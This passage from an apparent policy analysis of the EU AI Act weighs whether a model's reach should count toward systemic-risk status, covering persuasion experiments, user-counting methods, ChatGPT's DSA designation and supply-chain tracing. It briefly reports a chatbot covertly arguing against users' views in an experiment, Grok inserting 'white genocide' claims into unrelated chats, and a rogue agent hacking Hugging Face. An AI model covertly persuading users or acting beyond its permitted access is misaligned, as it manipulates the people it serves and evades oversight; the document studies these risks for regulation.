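| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight paid hours of research | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

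The AI also raised more money than canvassers did in a separate experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years.

Volume seems to explain much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. This supports the misinformation example, since people who use an unreliable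 model cannot be expected to notice and discount its errors.

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The researchers had also paid these participants to spend a median of 14 minutes talking about politics with a system instructed to persuade them, which is very different from opening a chatbot to plan a holiday.

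Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

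Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The effect on the broader three-question measure was statistically significant, but only barely.

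This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert group also rated its chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

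These results count against the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by changing its chatbot's instructions. They count less against the threat described by Röttger and colleagues, in which a biased model argues against AI regulation when someone asks about it, and so does not need to look for openings. A smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks is closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted answer to a direct question can have a modest effect that lasts at least a few weeks.

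According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.5% were about elections or voting.

Reach can make up for a weak effect. If covert argument really moves opinion by 1 point, it changes 500,000 answers across 50 million users. Openly persuasive conversations, at 21 points each, would have to reach 2.4 million people to change as many. A large audience also multiplies the uncertainty. The confidence interval above allows anything from 800,000 answers moved away from the position argued for to 1.85 million moved toward it.

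There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviews the laboratory results and concludes that they have not turned into persuasion in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that influence may be harder to achieve in practice than in experiments. This is decent evidence against large, sudden effects but much weaker evidence against slow drift. A shift of a point or two over several years is very hard to detect without a control group, and when nearly everyone uses a model, few people are left to form one.

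Political influence is also only part of the threat model. These experiments measured opinions on policies and candidates or donations to charity, so they have little bearing on whether chatbots spread gender stereotypes or make cultures more alike. Röttger and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism for those effects but, so far, little evidence.

Still, the persuasion research gives some support to counting users. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than the content's persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass influence. If that holds for chatbots, a regulator worried about influence may learn more from the size of Plover's user base, 60 million, than from its score on a persuasion test.

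### Correcting a fault at the source

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues open their paper with this episode because it shows how a company that controls a popular chatbot could influence millions of people. Corrections can also reach many users at once. If Heron misreads foreign qualifications, Aldermoor can retrain it once and improve Siftwell's hiring tool and every competing tool that uses Heron. Otherwise each firm has to find and work around the fault itself, usually without access to the model's parameters or training data.

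The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, thinks that EU law does too little to make developers fix such faults. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT points out that the provider of a high-risk system only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. Redesigning the system may do nothing about a fault in the model. Many products that contain a systemic-risk model are also not high-risk, so those rules do not apply to them.

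Regulators therefore have a reason to care about reach even if popular models are no more dangerous than others, because a correction is more valuable when it improves more products. Wide use also reduces the effort of inspection per user. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's output, so independent auditors could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers. One audit would protect everyone who uses that version of the chatbot.

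However, the developer cannot see the context in which its model is used. Suppose Aldermoor trains Heron to refuse all questions about lethal doses of medicine. This might protect a suicidal teenager using Aldermoor's own chatbot, but it would severely limit a tool that a poison-control centre has built on Heron. Even the seemingly simple correction for Ines depends on context, because whether a foreign diploma is good enough varies by job and country. A mistaken correction also spreads as widely as a good one.

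Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, raised this objection in December 2024 in its comments on the first draft of the Code of Practice. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) warns that a "context-agnostic approach" at the model level could handle some risks badly, and argues that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context to be evaluated meaningfully at that level. The claim about persuasion goes too far, because researchers have since measured and compared the persuasiveness of many models. But a persuasion score does not show whether a model is cheating a pensioner or helping someone quit smoking, and the right safeguard depends on which it is.

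The final Code partly meets the objection. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, asks developers to consider the other software into which people may integrate their model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, and to cooperate with downstream firms. That should work reasonably well for behaviour that is a fault in any product, such as inventing drug names or court cases. Where the right answer depends on the product, the downstream firm will often know it better than the developer.

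### Severe risks or present harms

Someone could accept all this and still want regulators to concentrate on capability, because the most capable models could cause far worse harm. Suppose an advanced model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, twice that of the medication example even if all 500 of those cases are fatal. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected toll falls to 100 and the popular model looks worse. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about it. Comparing expected deaths also ignores the fact that a society may not recover from a catastrophe, whereas it can learn from 500 separate accidents.

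A reach criterion could also make regulation less focused. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in a statement with the final text that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A reach criterion would bring in more companies, some with quite ordinary models. Röttger and colleagues concede that this could make compliance more burdensome and draw attention away from what some people consider the most critical risks. They add that rules about bias may be more contentious in countries where people see it as a political question rather than a safety problem.

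The Commission also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of its model evaluation unit a few days before enforcement began. A year earlier, the chairs had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone. Supervising popular models would also require different expertise, since testing whether a model can help make a virus has little in common with testing whether it reinforces stereotypes. The Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

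Critics of this approach say that it neglects harms that are already widespread. In its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face argued that systemic harm would probably come mainly from unintended damage caused by companies deploying immature AI on an enormous scale, which the list of systemic risks almost entirely missed. Its example was faulty AI-written code causing a global outage like the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. It also worried that several biased systems could compound one another's effects on the same group of people.

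Hugging Face has an interest in this, because many small developers publish their models on its platform and it feared they could not afford to test for speculative dangers. But organisations without that interest made similar complaints. CDT Europe (2024) noted that discrimination came last in the draft's list despite extensive evidence of bias in existing models, and called the priorities "backwards". CAIDP, a policy group, wanted the Code to recognise "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk.

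The critics mostly lost, and neither discrimination nor privacy is among the final Code's four specified risks. Events have since weakened their case on loss of control. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), its response to the third draft, described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. In July 2026, as Stan reports, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

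The widespread harms are still real, but this suggests that the critics should have argued for adding them to the list without dismissing the dangers already on it. The two kinds of risk also overlap more than either side tends to admit. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern is common, some discrimination gets worse as models become more capable and could meet even the narrow definition of systemic risk.

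It is also unclear whether moving a popular model to the upper level would help. Röttger and colleagues checked the duties in the third draft and found that most were general enough to apply. For example, a developer could report tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. But other duties, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, would do little about a chatbot that gives 60 million people slanted answers. For a model like that, lighter duties focused on bias testing and incident reporting would probably do more good for the money, but the Act has no level between its existing two.

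## Counting the people and businesses that use a model

The AI Office needs to know how many people use a model before it can give any weight to the model's popularity, and for most models nobody has published a number. Röttger and colleagues followed their argument about influence on beliefs by proposing a way to produce one.

### The Joint Research Centre's method

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type into a chatbot, developers who send requests through an API, and office workers who upload contracts for analysis. It excludes people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. As under the Code of Practice, the recruiters who use Siftwell's tool count and Ines does not.

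Röttger and colleagues leave out indirect exposure because almost every internet user comes across the output of the major models, so including it would make the count useless. This is a good reason to ignore people who glimpse an AI-made advertisement, but a weaker one for ignoring Ines, since the employers know how many applicants the tool has ranked, and that number is far smaller than the population of Europe.

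The job of counting would fall on whichever organisation makes the model available to users, because it holds the logs. The study calls this organisation a provider, but the AI Act uses that word for the developer, so "host" is clearer. Aldermoor hosts Heron in its own chatbot, Cumulon in its cloud catalogue and Siftwell in its hiring tool. Every month, each host would send the regulator a simple spreadsheet with up to three numbers for each general-purpose model it offers:

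- the registered users who sent the model more than N requests in a period T through an app, website or other user interface;
- the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) that sent more than N requests without anyone registering;
- the API accounts that sent more than N requests.

The regulator would then add up the numbers for each model across all hosts.

The study ranks registered users first because one account usually means one person, and hosts can tell fairly easily which users are in the EU. IP addresses are a less accurate substitute because someone who uses a chatbot at home and on the train may be counted twice, and an office of 200 people may be counted as one person. For APIs, the study prefers counting accounts to counting keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself, because one customer can create dozens of keys and a key isn't tied to a particular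 model. Counting requests would measure people even less accurately, since one customer may send millions.

An API account could belong to a student or to a company whose app has millions of users, so counting accounts alone can badly underestimate reach. Röttger and colleagues solve this by also treating the company behind the app as a host that has to report its own users.

They suggest one month for T, since most firms already track use monthly. N should be more than one, to leave out people who tried a model once, but low enough to include casual users. They do not propose a figure for N.

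The method depends on companies reporting honestly, and the study considers two ways to estimate use without relying on their reports. The first is to use public signs of popularity, such as search volume, news coverage or stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. But these cannot show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, and some are easy to inflate. The second is to survey the public. But most people know that they use ChatGPT without knowing which version of which model answers them, and the regulator would have to repeat a large survey in every member state about once a month.

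### Two thresholds and three exclusions

The proposal needs two thresholds. The first would exempt small hosts from reporting, and the second would set the number of users at which a model's reach starts to affect its classification.

A host would count its users across all its general-purpose models to determine whether it meets the reporting threshold. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to a test based on revenue or staff because a tiny company can serve many people. They expect the threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of hosts to report. The regulator could adjust the threshold to cover, say, 90% of all use. A host that had passed the threshold would keep reporting until it could show that it no longer met it.

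The trigger would apply to a model's total users across all hosts, and would probably be in the millions. Nobody can choose either number well yet, because nobody knows how many hosts there are or how many users each has. The study therefore suggests collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds. This is sensible, but companies lobbying over the trigger would then know exactly which number would exempt them.

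The count leaves out indirect exposure and also individuals who run a model on their own computer for personal use. These individuals are unlikely to add up to millions, and making them report would be impractical. An employer that runs a model for its staff still counts as a host. The study also sets aside models that matter because of where people use them, such as in hospitals or power grids. Wren, the small medical model, would score at most 40,000, and its patients would not be included in that figure.

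The most serious gap is that Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the AI Act allows a regulator to demand these reports. The Commission can require Aldermoor to supply information about Heron because Aldermoor is the model provider. It is much less clear that Cumulon and Siftwell, which do not provide the model, would have to submit a monthly count of Heron's users. Without those counts, the method cannot correct for undercounting.

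### A worked count

Suppose a model called Dunlin has users, defined as people in the EU who sent more than N requests in one month. Dunlin's developer has 6 million users in its own app and 2,000 API accounts. Two of those accounts belong to companies that run their own apps on Dunlin, one with 3 million users and the other with 400,000. One million people use two of the three apps, and nobody uses all three.

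| What the regulator counts | Users | Above a trigger of 9 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's app and API accounts | 6.002 million | No |
| The same, plus the two outside apps | 9.402 million | Yes |
| The same, with each person counted once | About 8.4 million | No |

The first row gives the count the developer can report from its own records, which misses more than a quarter of the people who use Dunlin. The second gives the count the study's method would produce. The third subtracts the million people counted twice and the two API accounts whose users the regulator has already counted through their apps. This third count is the closest to the definition of reach, but the regulator cannot calculate it because each host reports only a total.

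Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can count people twice, but expect the overall effect to be negligible. It would be negligible for a model with 60 million users and a trigger of 9 million, but it inflates Dunlin's count by about 12%, which lifts the count above the trigger even though the true number of users is below it.

Hosts could remove duplicates by comparing scrambled versions of their users' email addresses, but competitors would have to share personal data every month, and anyone who signed up with two addresses would still be counted twice. An occasional survey might be good enough. The study is right that people cannot name the model they use, but they can name their apps, which is all the regulator needs to estimate the overlap.

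Smaller choices also matter when the total is near the trigger. If the 400,000-user app failed to report, the total in the second row would fall to 9.002 million, and only the 2,000 API accounts would keep Dunlin above the trigger. If N were 1 and a fifth of the people using the developer's app sent between two and five requests a month, raising N to 5 would remove 1.2 million people from the count and lower the total to 8.2 million, even though no one's use had changed. A regulator could reduce the problem by acting only when a model exceeds the trigger by a clear margin for several months in a row.

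### What "10,000 registered business users" could mean

The EU AI Act sets a presumption at 10,000 business users. Annex XIII counts the "registered business users" that a model "has been made available to", and each of those terms is open to dispute. Negotiators took the number from platform law without the accompanying definitions.

"Made available" most naturally means "offered". If Cumulon has 30,000 business customers in the EU and adds Heron to its catalogue, all of them can now use Heron, so on this reading the model immediately reaches three times the threshold, even if no one has sent it a request. A narrower reading would include only businesses that had signed up for Heron in particular or had used it, but the drafters could easily have written "used by" if they had meant that. The annex also doesn't specify a period, so a business that cancelled its contract two years ago might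 still count, in which case the number can only rise.

The annex does not specify with whom users must be "registered". If only accounts with the model provider count, Heron's total excludes every customer that Cumulon brings it. If accounts with any host count, Aldermoor cannot know its total. The word might also refer to companies on an official business register, but this is unlikely because the annex mentions "registered end-users", most of whom are presumably private individuals.

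The Act does not define "business user". The annex to the Digital Markets Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex C*, counts each distinct business account as one business user. A manufacturer with 50,000 employees and a single account therefore counts as one business user, while a bakery chain whose forty shops each opened an account counts as forty. A freelance translator who works all day with a personal subscription may not count at all. The rule is crude, but different companies applying it would get comparable numbers.

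The Digital Markets Act also specifies what makes a user active. A business on an online marketplace counts only if it listed an item or completed a transaction during the year, according to Prighter's *Annex E*. For end users, companies must submit data from logged-in use if they have it, because, as Prighter's *Annex B* explains, this data carries less risk of counting the same person twice. Prighter's *Annex D* makes the company responsible for avoiding undercounting and overcounting, and for explaining its method. The AI Act has no equivalent rules.

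The threshold of 10,000 businesses is also low, at roughly one in 3,000 of the more than 30 million in the EU. Plover, the free chatbot model with 60 million users, has only 400 companies on its API. But one of those companies might sell accounting software built on Plover to 15,000 small firms. That single contract would take Plover past the threshold if those firms count, and would leave its total at 400 if they don't.

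On the broad readings, nearly every commercially successful model would meet the threshold, and the presumption would show little more than that European businesses can buy the model. The harm is limited because the number decides only one of seven criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" and refers to the "number of business and end users", without the word "registered". The Commission therefore has some room to ask for more useful figures, such as how many business accounts, with any host, used the model in the past year.

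The Joint Research Centre's method, as it stands, would not give the number of businesses that use a model. Its API figure mixes businesses with individual developers, and its app figures count people rather than the firms they work for. Hosts would have to count businesses separately.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include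 assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security.

The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to people's queries partly by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The classification also determined which users OpenAI had to count. Under the DSA, companies publish a new average of their monthly users every six months, and OpenAI's covers only ChatGPT's search features. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two figures below, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the latest.

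| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Commission acted on the figure of 159.1 million, more than three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI had first declared a number above the threshold for the period ending eleven months earlier.

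The true number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT must be higher than the DSA figure of 159.1 million, but how much higher cannot be determined from that figure. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that the published figures cover only search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the 159.1 million as "only a slice" of the user base, since many conversations never involve the web.

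The counting rules explain the omission. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), guidance from officials that does not bind the Commission, tells search engines to count people who submit a query and see indexed content. They need not have registered, and there is no minimum number of queries like the study's N. Suppose two people ask ChatGPT about the same medicine, and it answers one from its training and searches the web for the other. Only the second person counts as a search user. OpenAI's figure can therefore rise because more people use ChatGPT or because ChatGPT searches the web more often for existing users. The near-tripling in mid-2025 may well reflect both.

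The Commission often counts only part of a service under the DSA. PYMNTS reported that it designated WhatsApp because the app's channels feature, which lets people broadcast to followers, had 51.7 million users. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for private messages. With ChatGPT, however, search and conversation happen in the same window. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of an election. A request for the names of local candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. That conversation is closer to the influence on beliefs that concerns Röttger and colleagues. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way to include it, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function might be one. Until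 the Commission or a court takes a position, it is unclear whether the DSA covers the chat function, which is the more worrying part of the service and has no published user count.

### Who checks the count

The DSA figures come from the companies. In its list of designated services, the Commission warns that publishing a company's figure does not mean accepting the method behind it (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). ChatGPT's figure is three and a half times the threshold, so the method hardly matters in its case. But Roblox declared 46.6 million users, and an overstatement of 4% could have put it over the threshold.

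The fashion retailer Zalando argued in court that the number of users is a poor test of systemic risk, and that vague rules led each platform to count differently. Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* explains why the EU's General Court rejected both arguments in September 2025. The court accepted the number of users as an appropriate criterion, even though it seemed to recognise that social media may be riskier than shops. It also accepted that some companies would overestimate their numbers, but considered this harmless because designation depends on passing a threshold, not on the exact number.

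That reasoning works for a service far above the threshold but not for one close to it. If the DSA's threshold were 9 million and Dunlin were a platform, it would be designated only because of an overestimate. The court's preference for overcounting is a choice between two kinds of error, and it makes sense if missing a risky service is much worse than burdening a safe one.

The same court was stricter about the fees that designated companies pay, which are partly proportional to their number of users. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled the Commission's fee decision because, Garot explains, the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, and the court wanted one method for every use of the count under the DSA. It gave the Commission a year to adopt one. The Commission appealed, and in February 2026 *EU deprioritizes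 setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the work had become a lower priority for the Commission.

The Zalando ruling offers some encouragement to supporters of a reach criterion for AI models, since an EU court accepted a plain head count as a test for systemic risk. But unlike the DSA, under which 45 million users are enough for designation, the AI Act does not treat any number of users as sufficient. The DSA has also required companies to publish user counts twice a year for more than three years, yet the Commission still has no binding method for counting a website's users, and a model's users are harder to count.

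### When one service contains several models

The DSA counts the users of a service, whereas the AI Act classifies models. ChatGPT offers more than one model, and developers also use OpenAI's models in other products, so the figure of 159.1 million is not the reach of any particular model. It gives only a loose minimum for the most widely used one. If 159.1 million people use a service in a given month and three models answer all their requests, at least one model must have reached 53 million people, but the figure does not show which one.

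New versions complicate the count further. Suppose Dunlin's developer updates the model in its app halfway through the month. Of the app's 6 million users, 4 million use the old version and 5 million use the new one, so 3 million use both. If the regulator treats the versions as separate models, each has fewer users than the app's 6 million. If it adds the two figures together, it counts 3 million people twice and gets a total of 9 million.

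The Commission generally treats all versions from the same large pre-training run as one model, which would give the correct count of 6 million. To report that number, the host would have to count each person only once across versions, but the study's example of a model is a single dated release, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Hosts would also need to know which releases belong to the same model, so the model provider would have to publish a list.

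Some chatbots choose a model automatically for each request, perhaps sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. Suppose N is 3 and someone sends twelve requests in a month, which the software divides equally among four models. Each model receives three requests, but the rule requires *more* than three, so this fairly regular user isn't counted as a user of any of them. A company could lower the reported reach of all its models this way, intentionally or not.

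One remedy is to apply N to the service as a whole and count the person as a user of every model that answered at least once. The host's logs should make this possible, because the software has to record where it sends each request. The drawback is that a model that answers one question in a hundred would look as popular as one that answers the other ninety-nine.

Even "direct interaction" becomes unclear when several models work on the same request. A small model may check a message for dangerous content before a larger one replies. The small model processes the user's words, but the user never sees its output and probably doesn't know it exists. The study leaves out spam filters, which suggests leaving out the safety model as well. But if the safety model wrongly blocked questions in Polish, everyone using the service in Polish would notice.

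### Requests that no person sends

An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday may type one sentence, which leads the agent to send the model 300 requests. The study's method correctly counts this as one user. But the 300 requests put that person above any plausible N, while someone who asks a chatbot two questions about an illness may fall below it. N therefore no longer separates regular users from people who tried the model once.

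Other agents run on a schedule, without anyone giving an instruction. An insurer whose agent processes 200,000 claims a month through a single API account would add only one to the model's user count. The claimants do not count because they never interact with the model, and perhaps no employee does either. If the insurer instead gave each of 10,000 agents its own business account, a rule like the one in the Digital Markets Act could count them as 10,000 business users, enough on their own to meet the AI Act's presumption.

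The DSA lets companies exclude bots they can identify from their user counts, and officials wrote that guidance with fake visitors and scrapers in mind. An agent that looks something up for its owner is also automated, but it serves a real person. Excluding all agents would hide a growing share of how people use these models, while counting each agent as a person would let a company create users at will. Linking each agent to the person or firm it works for is the better rule, though it would still count a whole firm, such as an insurer, as one user.

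The AI Act also lets the Commission designate such a model under a separate criterion in Annex XIII. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" under this criterion. The insurer's model could therefore move to the upper level because of what it can do unsupervised, even if almost no one uses it directly.

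## Tracing use through resellers, embedded products and open weights

The Joint Research Centre's method works only if the regulator knows which hosts to ask, and the model provider often cannot name them all. Researchers have used public documents, download logs and the models' own outputs to try to trace where models go.

### Access resold by cloud companies

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the supply chain as a directed graph. Each model or dataset is a point, and an arrow runs from it to anything built from it. Builders usually know which models and datasets they used directly, and may know what those were built from, but they rarely know the whole graph. The paper represents this by limiting a builder's knowledge to *m* steps back along the arrows.

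Firms have a similar problem tracing a model forward to its users. Suppose each firm in Heron's chain knows only its own customers, so that *m* is 1. Aldermoor can tell the regulator about Cumulon, Cumulon about Siftwell, and Siftwell about the employer in Ghent. If Siftwell also licensed its ranking software to a payroll company that sold it under another name, the regulator would have to question a fourth firm to find the employers using that version. If any firm refuses to answer or has kept no records, the regulator can't trace use beyond that firm.

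*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of OpenAI's models reaching users through other companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used the models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Google's cloud also serves them, and IBM rents them for clients whose applications need a larger model than IBM's own. A count of accounts held directly with OpenAI could miss everyone who uses the models in these ways.

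To build their map, Cen and colleagues started with 36 model providers and ran Google searches for each month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The map covers about 9,700 organisations and people, but most of their analysis uses a stricter version with 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships.

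In a manual check of 50 random entries from the map, 45 were right on every point examined. One had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available or could not be checked. The entries are therefore mostly reliable, and the map's omissions are the larger problem. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document, so many would have been missed if a company had not issued a press release. The map omits private deals altogether, along with much of what companies announce in languages other than English.

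The map also has no figures for use. The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI appears in 35 documents from April 2026 alone, but that count measures press interest. OpenAI has 311 direct supply relationships, including those with its own suppliers, and 852 organisations two steps downstream. The second figure doesn't measure use either, because Microsoft sells many other products, and a company that only rents servers from it can count as downstream of OpenAI without using an OpenAI model. A regulator could usefully consult the map to decide whom to question, but could not use it to estimate how many people use a model.

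### Products that do not name their model

Siftwell chose Heron by name from Cumulon's catalogue, but the employer may know only that it bought a hiring tool. Siftwell could also replace Heron with a rival model overnight without telling anyone.

*Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, was an early attempt to map datasets, models and applications together. By March 2023 they had recorded 262 of these from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them, working by hand from research papers, news articles, press releases and lists of start-ups. Dependencies were fairly easy to find for anything described in a research paper, but for commercial products they were often "almost entirely unknown".

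One chain that Bommasani and colleagues could trace ran from GPT-4 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, and then to Word. Someone who asked Word to shorten a letter was using OpenAI's model without opening an OpenAI product. Bommasani and colleagues also included a field for each application's monthly active users, to the nearest order of magnitude. If companies published that number and named the models their applications use, anyone could add up a rough figure for each model's reach.

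They compared this with the car industry. American regulators have recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966, and can trace a bad batch of brakes to the cars that contain it or work back from several faulty cars to a shared part. AI had no equivalent authority or records. The comparison makes tracing AI look slightly easier than it is, since a brake stays in the car until a mechanic removes it, whereas a software company can change models between one request and the next. A useful register would therefore need to record dates as well as names.

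Developers could fill some of the gaps by publishing what they know. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators and added companies, but some developers did stop disclosing information they had published before. The use and impact of models after release were among the least disclosed subjects, and impact had also scored lowest in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

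Several of the indicators are close to what the AI Office would want to know:

- how much people use the model, and through which distribution channels;
- how use divides among countries, and between consumers and businesses;
- the five main outside products that contain the model;
- the five businesses that use it most;
- monthly active users of the developer's own five main products.

Even a perfect score on these indicators would leave much of a model's use untraced. Lists of five would probably omit a firm the size of Siftwell, and a popular model could have thousands of such customers. Some indicators cover only channels where the developer has usage data, so a company could answer them in full and still leave out most resale and every downloaded copy. But IBM's score of 95 suggests that commercial secrecy is a choice, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

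### Why downloads are not users

When a model's weights are public, download counts are the obvious substitute for user numbers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, made between June 2020 and August 2025. The team included Hugging Face employees and had access to the platform's internal logs.

Longpre and colleagues could not use raw download counts because automated downloads inflated them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small, old model, whenever vLLM's developers test changes to the code. The researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

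An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose three kinds of user download the same model over a year.

| Who downloads it | Raw downloads | At most one per day | People who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers | 1 | 1 | 3,000,000 |
| A test program that fetches it 40 times a day | 14,600 | 365 | 0 |
| 500 hobbyists, once each | 500 | 500 | 500 |

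The daily limit cuts the test program's total by a factor of 40, but the program still counts for 365 times as much as the company that serves three million people. No filter on the logs can fix the first row, because the logs record nothing after the company receives the file.

For some of their results, Longpre and colleagues also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. This removes most of the automatic traffic to old models, and they reason that better or more efficient versions usually appear within a year. The cutoff is sensible for studying developers' current preferences, but it would be a bad rule for a regulator. A hospital may keep using the same model for years after hobbyists have switched to newer ones, so Wren, the medical model, could disappear from the count while doctors still relied on it.

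Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies" for use and recommend using them to study trends and relative popularity. Röttger and colleagues rejected public signs of popularity as a measure of reach for much the same reason.

### Copies of copies

People who download a model often change it and publish the result. They may fine-tune it (train it further), quantize it (store its parameters less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper computer), or merge its parameters with those of other models. They may also publish an adapter, a small add-on file that alters the model's behaviour.

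Some organisations now do little except repackage other people's models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models in Longpre and colleagues' data. One of the ten most downloaded recent models was a compressed version of Meta's Llama. Whether those downloads should be credited to Meta or to the repackager depends on what is being measured. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credited them to the base model, which is better for measuring reach because people running the compressed version are still using Llama.

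Tracing the use of an open-weight model requires knowing which models were derived from it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg reconstructed family trees for the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), using the labels in which developers name a "parent" model. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen direct descendants, thirteen quantized and five fine-tuned. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions, so a regulator who looked only at direct descendants would miss them.

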